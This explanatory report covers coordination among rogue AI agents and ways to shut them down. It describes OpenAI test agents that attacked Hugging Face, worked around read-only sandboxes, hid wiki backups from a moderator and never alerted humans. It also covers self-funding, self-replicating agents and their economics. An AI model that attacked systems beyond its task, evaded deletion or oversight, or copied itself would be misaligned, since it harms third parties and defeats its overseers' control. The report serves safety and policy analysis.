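Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One answered this objection by noting that the task was impossible and adding, "peers doing it. We should continue." This is close to the copying that Vaid measured, though these agents also had a practical reason to join in. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

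### Coordinators without a mandate

About ten hours after the board's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder concluded that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a file of its own findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then began dividing up the work among other agents, although nobody had appointed it leader.

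The founder wrote down what it knew, and another agent could use it straight away, which shows how little a handover between agents may involve. The founder was still available to the group, since it kept running for hours afterwards and tried out other agents' discoveries. Agents' machines sometimes reset and wiped their recent memory, so some agents also used the board to back up their notes. One found messages there that it had written but did not remember sending.

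Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5%, because it was less active and other coordinators had emerged around the attack on Hugging Face. Both figures are rough, since the investigators had to compare two ways of identifying an assignment. Agents often passed on parts of the work the successor gave them, so its influence extended beyond the agents it messaged directly. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

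Stopping the successor on 9 July might therefore have disrupted a lot of work, but two days later other agents were giving out about 95% of assignments.

The investigation did not cover why the others obeyed. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so a request from a stranger on the board may have looked like a legitimate instruction.

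Some agents obeyed even when doing so put their own task at risk. The successor assigned several long-running agents to recruit others that had little budget left and could run risky experiments for the group. A failed experiment could ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective", then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

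Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 became a coordinator after it ran commands on the company's servers. It and an agent called LILY assigned others to separate lines of attack. The founder's successor also sent some assignments, but seemed to lose interest when they turned up no link between Hugging Face and the programs the agents were supposed to break into. Agents seem to have become coordinators because they had something the others could use, such as a long budget or a new discovery. If so, removing a coordinator would do little to prevent another from emerging, because any agent that made the next discovery could take its place.

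### HOLD, VETO and STOP

Hundreds of agents worked on the same files and machines, and they often got in one another's way. They began to name an owner for a shared file or project. An agent posted HOLD when it wanted others to wait, and VETO or STOP to block an action. No software enforced these rules, so they worked only when the agents that read them complied.

Sometimes the agents followed rules even when it was inconvenient. One team had agreed that only one agent, B, could write to a shared store. When a file vanished from the store and B did not respond, a teammate, D, had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. The team had no formal line of succession, so D looked up how the group had handled an earlier case and followed that precedent. D announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when no one vetoed it. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

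In another case, an agent had got hold of someone's email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean deceiving a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The vetoing agent had also found the first way into Hugging Face.

The rules also failed. One agent announced a high-stakes action, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another agent posted a HOLD, then found that somebody had changed the team's files anyway.

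Any agent could in principle halt a proposal with a single veto, which gave each one more blocking power than a member of a quorum has. But silence counted as consent, so whoever set the deadline could decide the outcome. A proposal went ahead even if the other agents had stopped running, whereas a quorum requirement would have blocked it if enough members were silent.

Customs could also spread without anyone announcing them as rules. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. Other agents copied the pattern, and by the end of 13 July the investigators could link about 19,500 messages to mailboxes.

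Anyone on the board could post under any name. Early on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a message without checking its signature.

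Before then, somebody at OpenAI who knew about the board could have posted a HOLD in a coordinator's name. Nobody is known to have tried. Genuine HOLDs had a mixed record, which suggests that only some agents would have obeyed a forged one. The signatures would have made forgery harder within five days of the board's first message.

### What grew back after the board was wiped

OpenAI had already destroyed one message board before these agents started work. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May on the same internal service, which supplied them with software. Their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased every message.

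Testing resumed on 7 July, and the first agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues saw started at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt service to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, 19 hours later. The main board followed that evening.

The new agents still tended to use improvised channels after the old notes were erased. According to OpenAI, the research model had gone through training while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such channels. Wiping the board did not change the model's weights, which probably carried the tendency into the new test.

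### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone. This is probably the closest any group of AI agents has come to having its leaders removed, though it seems to have happened by accident.

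Hugging Face later recovered part of the attackers' activity from its own logs and the logs of a machine the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's total of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and dividing them by the hours covered gives approximate hourly rates.

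| Day in July | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 (coordinators stop at about 01:30) | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 |

The attack continued after the coordinators stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, although the daily number of actions halved that day and halved again on 13 July. Even if the agents had worked at three times the previous day's average rate until 01:30, about 2,450 of the 3,892 actions on 12 July would have come after that time.

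Some of the most serious intrusions also came later. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials on the afternoon of 12 July, entered its internal network that night and downloaded source code early the next morning.

The remaining agents kept coordinating after the mass stop. About 26 hours later, at 03:06 UTC on 13 July, agents had prepared an attack on OpenAI's own software service and were waiting for a signal from others to launch it. An agent called CDA23 was an important coordinator that day, mainly of the work against OpenAI's systems, and helped introduce the signatures. It is less certain how much it directed what was left of the attack on Hugging Face.

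The loss of the coordinators does not fully explain the fall in activity. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the group also lost much of its workforce. The attack had yielded little that helped with the grader, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. No one knows why the agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because agents from two batches with different starting times stopped together and had not discussed running out of budget. The researchers did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this.

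How the eleven coordinators were chosen may also have affected the result. A list drawn up after the attack would tend to favour agents that were active at its peak, because an agent that took charge when most of the attack was over had less chance of ranking among the leaders. This makes the finding that all the coordinators stopped less remarkable than it sounds.

To separate these causes, investigators would have to stop only the coordinators in some groups and the same number of ordinary agents in others. The July evidence doesn't allow that comparison, but it shows that the remaining agents did not give up after losing the leading coordinators and many other agents at once. This fits the expectation, drawn from research on human groups, that removing leaders is less effective when a group has shared notes and capable replacements. The investigators did not trace how quickly the remaining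 agents replaced their coordinators.

### How the activity ended

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July. It revoked the agents' access and asked a cloud company to shut them out of a customer's machine they had been using as a base. One agent thought the errors it received meant the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another told the board that its line of attack no longer worked.

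Hugging Face protected itself by cutting off the agents' access, which did not require knowing who was coordinating the attack or whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face only on 20 July that its models were probably responsible. Cutting off access left the agents running, however, and those still active turned back to OpenAI's systems.

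The board also outlasted them, and a later set of agents rediscovered it and began using the signatures. On 19 July, agents that ran on a different OpenAI model and had taken no part in the original attack found material that the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the software service. Removing what a group leaves behind may therefore matter as much as stopping its members.

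OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. After an alert on 27 June, its staff found agents using the service as a message board but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked anyone from starting the test again.

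By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the research model's family and had locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version still running. So even a company that held every copy took ten days from the alert to find them all. OpenAI has since worked on ways to halt such runs faster.

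OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. It could do this because the weights had stayed on its own computers. The agents had run commands on other companies' machines and stored files on outside services, but the model that chose their next step still ran at OpenAI. In the layer of weights, the network was a star with OpenAI at the hub, however many coordinators it had and wherever they sent their messages.

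### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, four independent researchers published evidence that a separate group of OpenAI agents had meanwhile turned DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers, into a message board. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes their count of 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to write to it and gave one another answers, apparently because their tasks had a time limit. They posted under 3,700 different self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

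*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents kept using the wiki despite a moderator's attempts to remove their posts. Agents began posting links to the wiki on 24 May, and the moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ so that these would be deleted last. One agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if its page disappeared.

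The moderator was in a weaker position than OpenAI had been when it wiped its own service. The moderator deleted pages one by one in alphabetical order, so the agents had time to notice and could tell which pages were safest. OpenAI erased everything at once on 6 July, but this achieved little more because it then started new agents on a model that had already learned to look for such channels.

Edits to the wiki fell to zero on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, but the test may have finished. Either way, the deletions had not stopped the agents, which apparently kept posting until they stopped running. A short burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July. It is unclear how those agents found the wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned in training which site to use. If so, each new set of agents could have returned to the wiki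 without reading any message from the previous set.

The fall to zero applies to only one website. Within days of the first report, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of the agents on 12 more sites, with activity before and after the period first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. The agents may therefore have moved elsewhere when the moderator intervened, or used several sites all along.

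Agents running on another developer's models have behaved similarly. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public software repository into a shared message board. Closing the channels that one group has used will therefore not stop the next from finding others.

The wiki's moderator could delete pages on one site but had no power over the agents that wrote them. OpenAI could stop those agents without finding any of the sites because, as in the other incident, the weights had stayed on its computers. But it first had to know what its agents were doing, and in both incidents outsiders were the first to tell the public. If the agents had been running on copies of the weights elsewhere, they could have kept working even after OpenAI shut down every test it was conducting.

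## Could an AI agent that pays for its own computing be shut down?

An AI agent that earns the money for its own computing could keep running after the person who launched it loses interest or dies. Shutting it down would then depend on the companies it does business with.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the most complete form of such an agent by four properties. The agent works without a person overseeing it (operational independence), and it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a sponsor (resource autonomy). It can also move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it can change its methods when conditions change.

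One proposal is that an agent could sustain itself by selling digital work for cryptocurrency, renting servers for copies of itself, and testing changes to its own tools before adopting them. The proposal describes four levels of progress toward this.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a person pays | That person closes the program or cancels its accounts |
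| 2 | Earn its own costs, but only on one host | The host shuts down the machine, however much money the agent has |
| 3 | Rent other machines and start copies there | Others remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also adapt to bans and falling income | The same, but the agent keeps changing its methods |

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no agent had reached the fourth level.

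### Disobeying, having no owner, and copying

People often confuse three kinds of AI agent: one that disobeys, one that no owner can switch off, and one that has copied itself. The American policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes the first two in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In Ball's terms, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were rogue, because they acted without any human's approval, but they were not sovereign, because their weights never left OpenAI's computers and somebody could have shut them down.

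An agent can also be beyond its owner's control while still doing what it was told. Qu and colleagues mostly discuss agents that keep the goal their developer chose, such as earning a steady income, and change only how they pursue it. The developer may later regret the goal but be unable to change it.

A model may copy itself because a researcher asked it to, so copying doesn't require disobedience or independence. The copies can run independently if they include an open-weight model's weights, but copies of only the agent's software and notes may still depend on one hosted model.

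### Agents with sealed keys

The closest existing examples come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024, ran a social media account and had its own cryptocurrency wallet. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its fans created a token whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. Ayrey later considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets and guide its development.

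Other developers have tried to lock themselves out of their agents by running them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, which generated the credentials for its X account and its wallet inside such an environment. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release allowed the credentials to be recovered afterwards.

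Sealed keys prevent other people from taking the agent's money or posting in its name, but whoever runs the server can still stop the copy running on it by switching off the machine.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, also lets agents reproduce. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a company that offers sealed computing, built it. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls it an experiment in open-ended evolution. Each agent issues a token on the Solana blockchain and supports itself through the token economy. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two offspring once its tokens have a total market value of $500,000. Holders of the parent's tokens vote on the offspring's characteristics and purpose.

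That $500,000 is a valuation, and the agent might not be able to sell its tokens for nearly that much. Its income depends on people continuing to buy a speculative asset. Qu and colleagues consider most agents of this kind fragile because they have only one way to make money and a platform can change its rules.

Spore.fun also depends on a few companies. Phala hosts the agents on its servers, and the agents issue their tokens through a single website, Pump.fun. The project has a kill switch that stops any agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. So although the agents are hard for an outsider to tamper with, a few parties could probably stop the whole experiment. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) treats this kind of independence as a matter of degree that depends on how well the underlying infrastructure resists interference.

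In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have created the first AI that pays for its own existence and improves and copies itself without human help. Vitalik Buterin objected that this would be bad for the world. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* also reports his argument that such agents are less sovereign than their makers suggest, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models they use.

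### Why developers give up control

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people with experience of these agents, most of them developers or founders, and analysed eight recorded talks from an industry summit. The main motive they found was trust. Buyers of a token worry that its founder will suddenly sell and leave them with the loss. One developer said the founder cannot do that if the agent holds the keys. Others wanted proof that nobody had secretly altered an agent entrusted with people's money.

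The same people worried about what would happen when an agent went wrong. One doubted anybody could prove a sealed agent had shut down for good. Another said the developers remained legally responsible for whatever their agent did, because they controlled whether it kept running. Agents can also be fooled. In the Spore.fun experiment, people flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about a token until it believed it owned the token.

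A kill switch would help with these problems, but buyers would then have to trust whoever holds it, which they wanted to avoid. Spore.fun's automatic switch partly avoids this by tying the shutdown to a market price, although the price is a poor measure of whether an agent is doing harm. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these views are. People who build such agents have reasons to stress their benefits, so their doubts about whether the agents are unstoppable are more persuasive. One interviewee said most would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or their access to other services.

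### What it takes for copies to multiply

Qu and colleagues give two conditions for self-funding agents to persist. An agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, which include running the model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. New copies must also appear faster than existing ones are removed.

A simple model can combine the two conditions. Suppose each copy earns r dollars a day, spends c dollars a day on computing, and needs K dollars to set up another copy. If it saves all its surplus for this, it can start (r − c)/K copies a day. If others remove copies at a rate of d a day, the population grows only if

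(r − c)/K > d

A copy lasts 1/d days on average, so on average it must earn more than the price of one successor before somebody removes it.

Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported that its cheap M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run. They also cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A leading model costs more to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. The table assumes that the agent runs all day and that setting up a copy costs $100.

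| Agent | Income per day | Computing per day | Surplus per day | Average survival needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, blog income | $28.60 | $24 | $4.60 | 22 days |
| Cheap model, five times the income | $143 | $24 | $119 | 20 hours |
| Cheap model, half the income | $14.30 | $24 | −$9.70 | Cannot grow |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, blog income | $28.60 | $262 | −$233 | Cannot grow |

The result is sensitive to small changes in income, and the income figure is the least reliable one because it comes from a developer's LinkedIn post about a single week. But an agent doesn't have to run all day. If it used GPT-6.2 Astra only when it had paid work, it would cover the cost of the model by earning more than $11 an hour. Skilled freelance programmers generally charge more than that, so finding clients and getting paid may be a bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

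In 2025, AI agents still struggled to do paid work well enough. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. They also thought agents made too many errors over long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour runs suggest that this second problem has become less severe, at least for work where the agent can check its own progress.

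Competition could limit growth even if nobody intervened. Ball expects agents to bid down the price of online work until it covers only their running costs, and therefore expects many of them to turn to crime, which may pay better. In the model, r falls as the number of copies rises, and growth stops when the surplus is just enough to replace the copies that others remove.

The model also shows that a controller does not have to catch every copy at once. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each starts new ones at a rate of 5% a day, and copies are removed at a rate of 10% a day. The expected number falls to one after about 138 days. But the removal rate would have to stay at 10% even for the last copies, which are probably the best hidden.

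Early removal is especially valuable because small populations can die out by chance even when conditions favour growth. If each copy starts new ones at a rate of b a day and is lost at a lower rate of d a day, independently of the others, a population of n copies eventually dies out with probability (d/b)ⁿ. With b at 5% and d at 4%, that probability is 80% for one copy and about 11% for ten.

### Can models copy themselves?

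In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that an agent might need to perform to copy itself and survive. They concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of doing so, but the models succeeded at many of the steps. According to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, the models could start cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping an installation stable.

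By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models access to vulnerable test servers and measured how often they broke in and set up a working copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, while the earlier Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 succeeded in 6% and 0%. A successful copy could repeat the process against a new target.

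Opus and GPT-5.4 were installing copies of Qwen, a family of open-weight models. To copy themselves, they would first have needed to get their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI. Real servers may also have better defences than the ones in the test. The result is therefore better evidence about whether an agent built on an open-weight model could spread than about whether the strongest hosted models could escape.

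An agent would not need income if it used computers without paying for them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in October that small models might be only months from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes. In simplified tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could already complete every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

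They thought such an agent might take days to double in number. If it took three days, defenders would have to raise the daily removal rate by about 23 percentage points to stop the growth. No bank or cloud company could end the spread by refusing payment. But small models on television boxes would be slow and less capable, and the boxes' owners would want the models removed, as botnet victims did.

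### Closing accounts and cutting off hosts

The narrowest response to an agent that does pay its way is to interfere with its money. On most blockchains nobody can close a wallet as a bank closes an account, but an agent still has to spend what it earns. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that the issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, can freeze them. Trading websites can also stop listing an agent's token. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, an investor's view of the market, calls agents "effectively unbanked" and says merchants will keep blocking them until agents have a standard way to prove who they represent.

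Freezing an agent's money may only suspend it. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, and that anybody can revive it by putting money in its wallet, even decades later. Freezing works better when copies of an agent share a wallet, because a court or company then has a single account to target. Qu and colleagues expect developers to favour shared wallets at first, because these let the developer take some of the profit.

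Cloud companies could check who is renting their computers. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated rental and requiring proof of a human customer for sensitive services. Ball would allow anonymous speech online but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing. Such checks held back the models in RepliBench, but an agent with money could pay a person to pass them. Websites already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. In a deliberately fictional scenario, Hu and Fangting imagine a future rule that every agent must have a human owner, and the scenario ends with an agent that invents one. It is plausible that such a rule could be evaded this way.

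A host can also shut down the agent's machine, and the provider of a hosted model can close the agent's account. This is enough to stop a single copy with one host. If copies run on machines from several companies, all of those companies have to act before the remaining copies can rent replacements. Network defenders found the same with botnets that had more than one channel.

A more ambitious approach would limit what agents can buy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, distinguish agent economies by how freely they trade with the human economy, and expect the present course to lead to very free trade between the two. If agents earned credits they could spend only inside a closed market, they could not use their profits to rent servers elsewhere. But a closed market would be less useful to the people and companies that want agents to work for them.

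### Last resorts

Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three ways the United States could respond on short notice, without waiting for other countries, if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. It finds none of them reliable.

The pulse would come from nuclear warheads exploding in space and induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. But ordinary building materials weaken it, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse could also destroy the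 power and communications people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might still recover from backups.

Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet:

- *Routing.* The large companies that carry traffic between networks could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Nearly all of them would have to do so at once, and many are outside the United States.
- *Domain names.* The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could turn them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easier option. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can connect by numerical address without using names at all.
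- *Physical connections.* Workers could disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

The internet has much of the redundancy that Baran wanted for military communications, which makes it harder for defenders to cut off an AI. Even shutting down the whole internet would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find the remaining copies without using the internet.

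Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work, though still speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing it could find. But a tool independent enough to defeat a capable AI might itself escape control, and restrictions that kept it safe might make it too weak.

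These doubts apply only to global, immediate, American measures. Vermeer deliberately left out local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says they would probably be better wherever the targets are known. Vermeer also argues that governments could act together quickly if they had planned for it.

### RAND's exercises

People would need to know what they were facing before they could decide to use any of these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times in 2025 with 50 current and former officials, analysts and other participants. The players acted as the American president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, they first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no clear culprit.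 A week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

The players could not settle on a response before they knew who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Preparing for conflict with China would make that cooperation very difficult.

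The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. Hugging Face later did something similar when it cut off its attackers before it knew whose agents they were. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. The designers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercises are evidence of how officials might react but don't show how likely such a crisis is.

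### Are self-funding agents inevitable?

Ball argues that sovereign agents will exist sooner or later whatever governments do. The abilities they need, such as managing money and working towards a goal for a long time, also make agents useful to customers. No one can impose good alignment (training that makes a model's aims safe) on every AI company. Ball has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents.

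The opposing view is that cloud companies, payment firms and the law can keep self-funding agents rare. Nearly all of today's agents rely on a hosted model, a rented server or a website that sells their tokens, which supports this view. Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries, and some developers will ignore the law.

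Ball's claim requires only one such agent, whereas the opposing view is about how many there will be. Both could be true, and Ball accepts that sovereign agents might stay few if working for themselves isn't profitable. Keeping the number low would be a considerable success against spam or petty fraud, but it is less reassuring when an agent can copy itself, because a small population may grow quickly if removals slow or income rises. Qu and colleagues note that early malware and botnets also looked marginal.

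Ball opposes a complete ban because it would shut agents out of legal work and push them towards crime, as drug prohibition did with the drug trade. The worry is reasonable, but in the growth model a ban could also reduce the number of agents. Agents that lost legal income would survive only if crime paid enough to cover their computing, so the ban's effect depends on how well companies and police can protect the money and machines that agents might steal.

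Ball would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, linked to the person responsible for it if there is one. Lawful agents without an owner could trade, while companies would refuse to serve criminal ones and freeze their assets. One version would penalise every ownerless agent running on the same model if enough of them committed crimes. This is meant to encourage developers, and the AI agents that increasingly do their research, to align the next model better. Applying the penalty would require a reliable way to tell which model an agent runs on, which Moltbook's operator did not have. Ball admits that nobody is close to building the system and doubts that the American government could lead the effort. Even if it were built, it would do little to control an agent that ran on hijacked devices and never needed to buy anything.

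## Can open-weight models be withdrawn after release?

OpenAI could disable the model behind the July attack because it held every copy of the weights. A developer can no longer do this once it has published a model's weights.

Hosted models are much easier to withdraw than open-weight ones, as Anthropic showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

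### What happens to published weights

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see how they use it or update their copy. The police could remotely update computers infected with Emotet, but a downloaded file of weights has no such connection to its developer.

People also alter their copies. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. Each altered file has a different digital fingerprint from the original, so a hosting site that searched only for exact copies would miss it.

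Nobody knows how many altered versions of open-weight models exist. In August 2026, the policy forum Just Security reported more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports more than 113,000 on Hugging Face. Neither figure includes versions that companies keep private.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

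Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images from written descriptions. The American company Runway published it on Hugging Face in 2022, and a dispute soon arose over whether Runway had the right to do so. In a discussion titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the model's page as having disputed rights but left it up while waiting for a formal legal request. The page stayed up for almost two more years.

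In 2024, AI safety experts reported in IEEE Spectrum that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face. It seemed to have been removed in response to their questions to companies about why they hosted image generators that may have been trained on real photographs of child sexual abuse. Runway had taken the model's page down itself, according to Hugging Face's current *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page. Another user has since uploaded the model again on that page.

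A community account had posted a replacement by 7 September 2024, within about two weeks of the removal. When a user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page showed an error, someone replied with the address of the replacement, which had "the same content". Another user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a notice telling people to switch to another copy. Switching took little more than changing an address.

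In April 2025, Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads of the replacement over the previous 30 days. Late that year, the 30-day figure was 2.36 million. These counts include automatic requests by software, so they do not give the number of people using the model. The fall may have had nothing to do with the withdrawal, because newer image generators had long since overtaken the model, which dates from 2022.

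The case shows that a developer achieves little by removing its own page. Hugging Face let the replacement and several other copies stay, so the case leaves open what a hosting site could do if it were determined to remove them.

### Four aims of a withdrawal

Whether a withdrawal can succeed depends on what it is meant to achieve, because each aim requires different parties to act.

| Aim | Who would have to act | How concentrated they are |
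|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | Everyone who holds one | Scattered, and mostly unknown |
| End easy access | Hosting sites, app stores, makers of programs that run models | A few large sites, though anyone can open another |
| End large-scale use | Cloud companies, firms that run models for customers, large employers | Dozens of companies with offices and data centres |
| Move users to a safer version | The developer, software makers that choose a default, employers, government buyers | One decision may move thousands of users |

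Deleting every copy of a popular model is practically impossible because a few of the many independent copies would almost certainly survive, and anyone who had one could upload it again.

Ending easy access is more realistic because so many people get their models from Hugging Face. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there over the past year, so the site could make a large share of them harder to find. But it is doubtful that Hugging Face would cooperate. In July 2026 it signed an open letter against restricting open-weight models, as did the code-sharing site GitHub and Ollama and LM Studio, whose programs run models on home computers. These companies might still remove one dangerous model while opposing a general ban. App stores could refuse phone apps that contain the model, but most desktop computers can install programs from anywhere.

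An American law that forced sites to remove Chinese models might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* attributes this view to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested using government purchasing rules instead. Even under such a law, a site in another country could still offer the files.

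Stopping large-scale use of an open-weight model does not require finding the files. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that running such a model for many users takes specialised chips, which are typically in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford. Many businesses therefore pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and charges for their output. Airbnb told Congress that it used a few Chinese models, and only through approved American providers. If those providers dropped the models, Airbnb would have to find another supplier or run them itself, even though the weights remained online.

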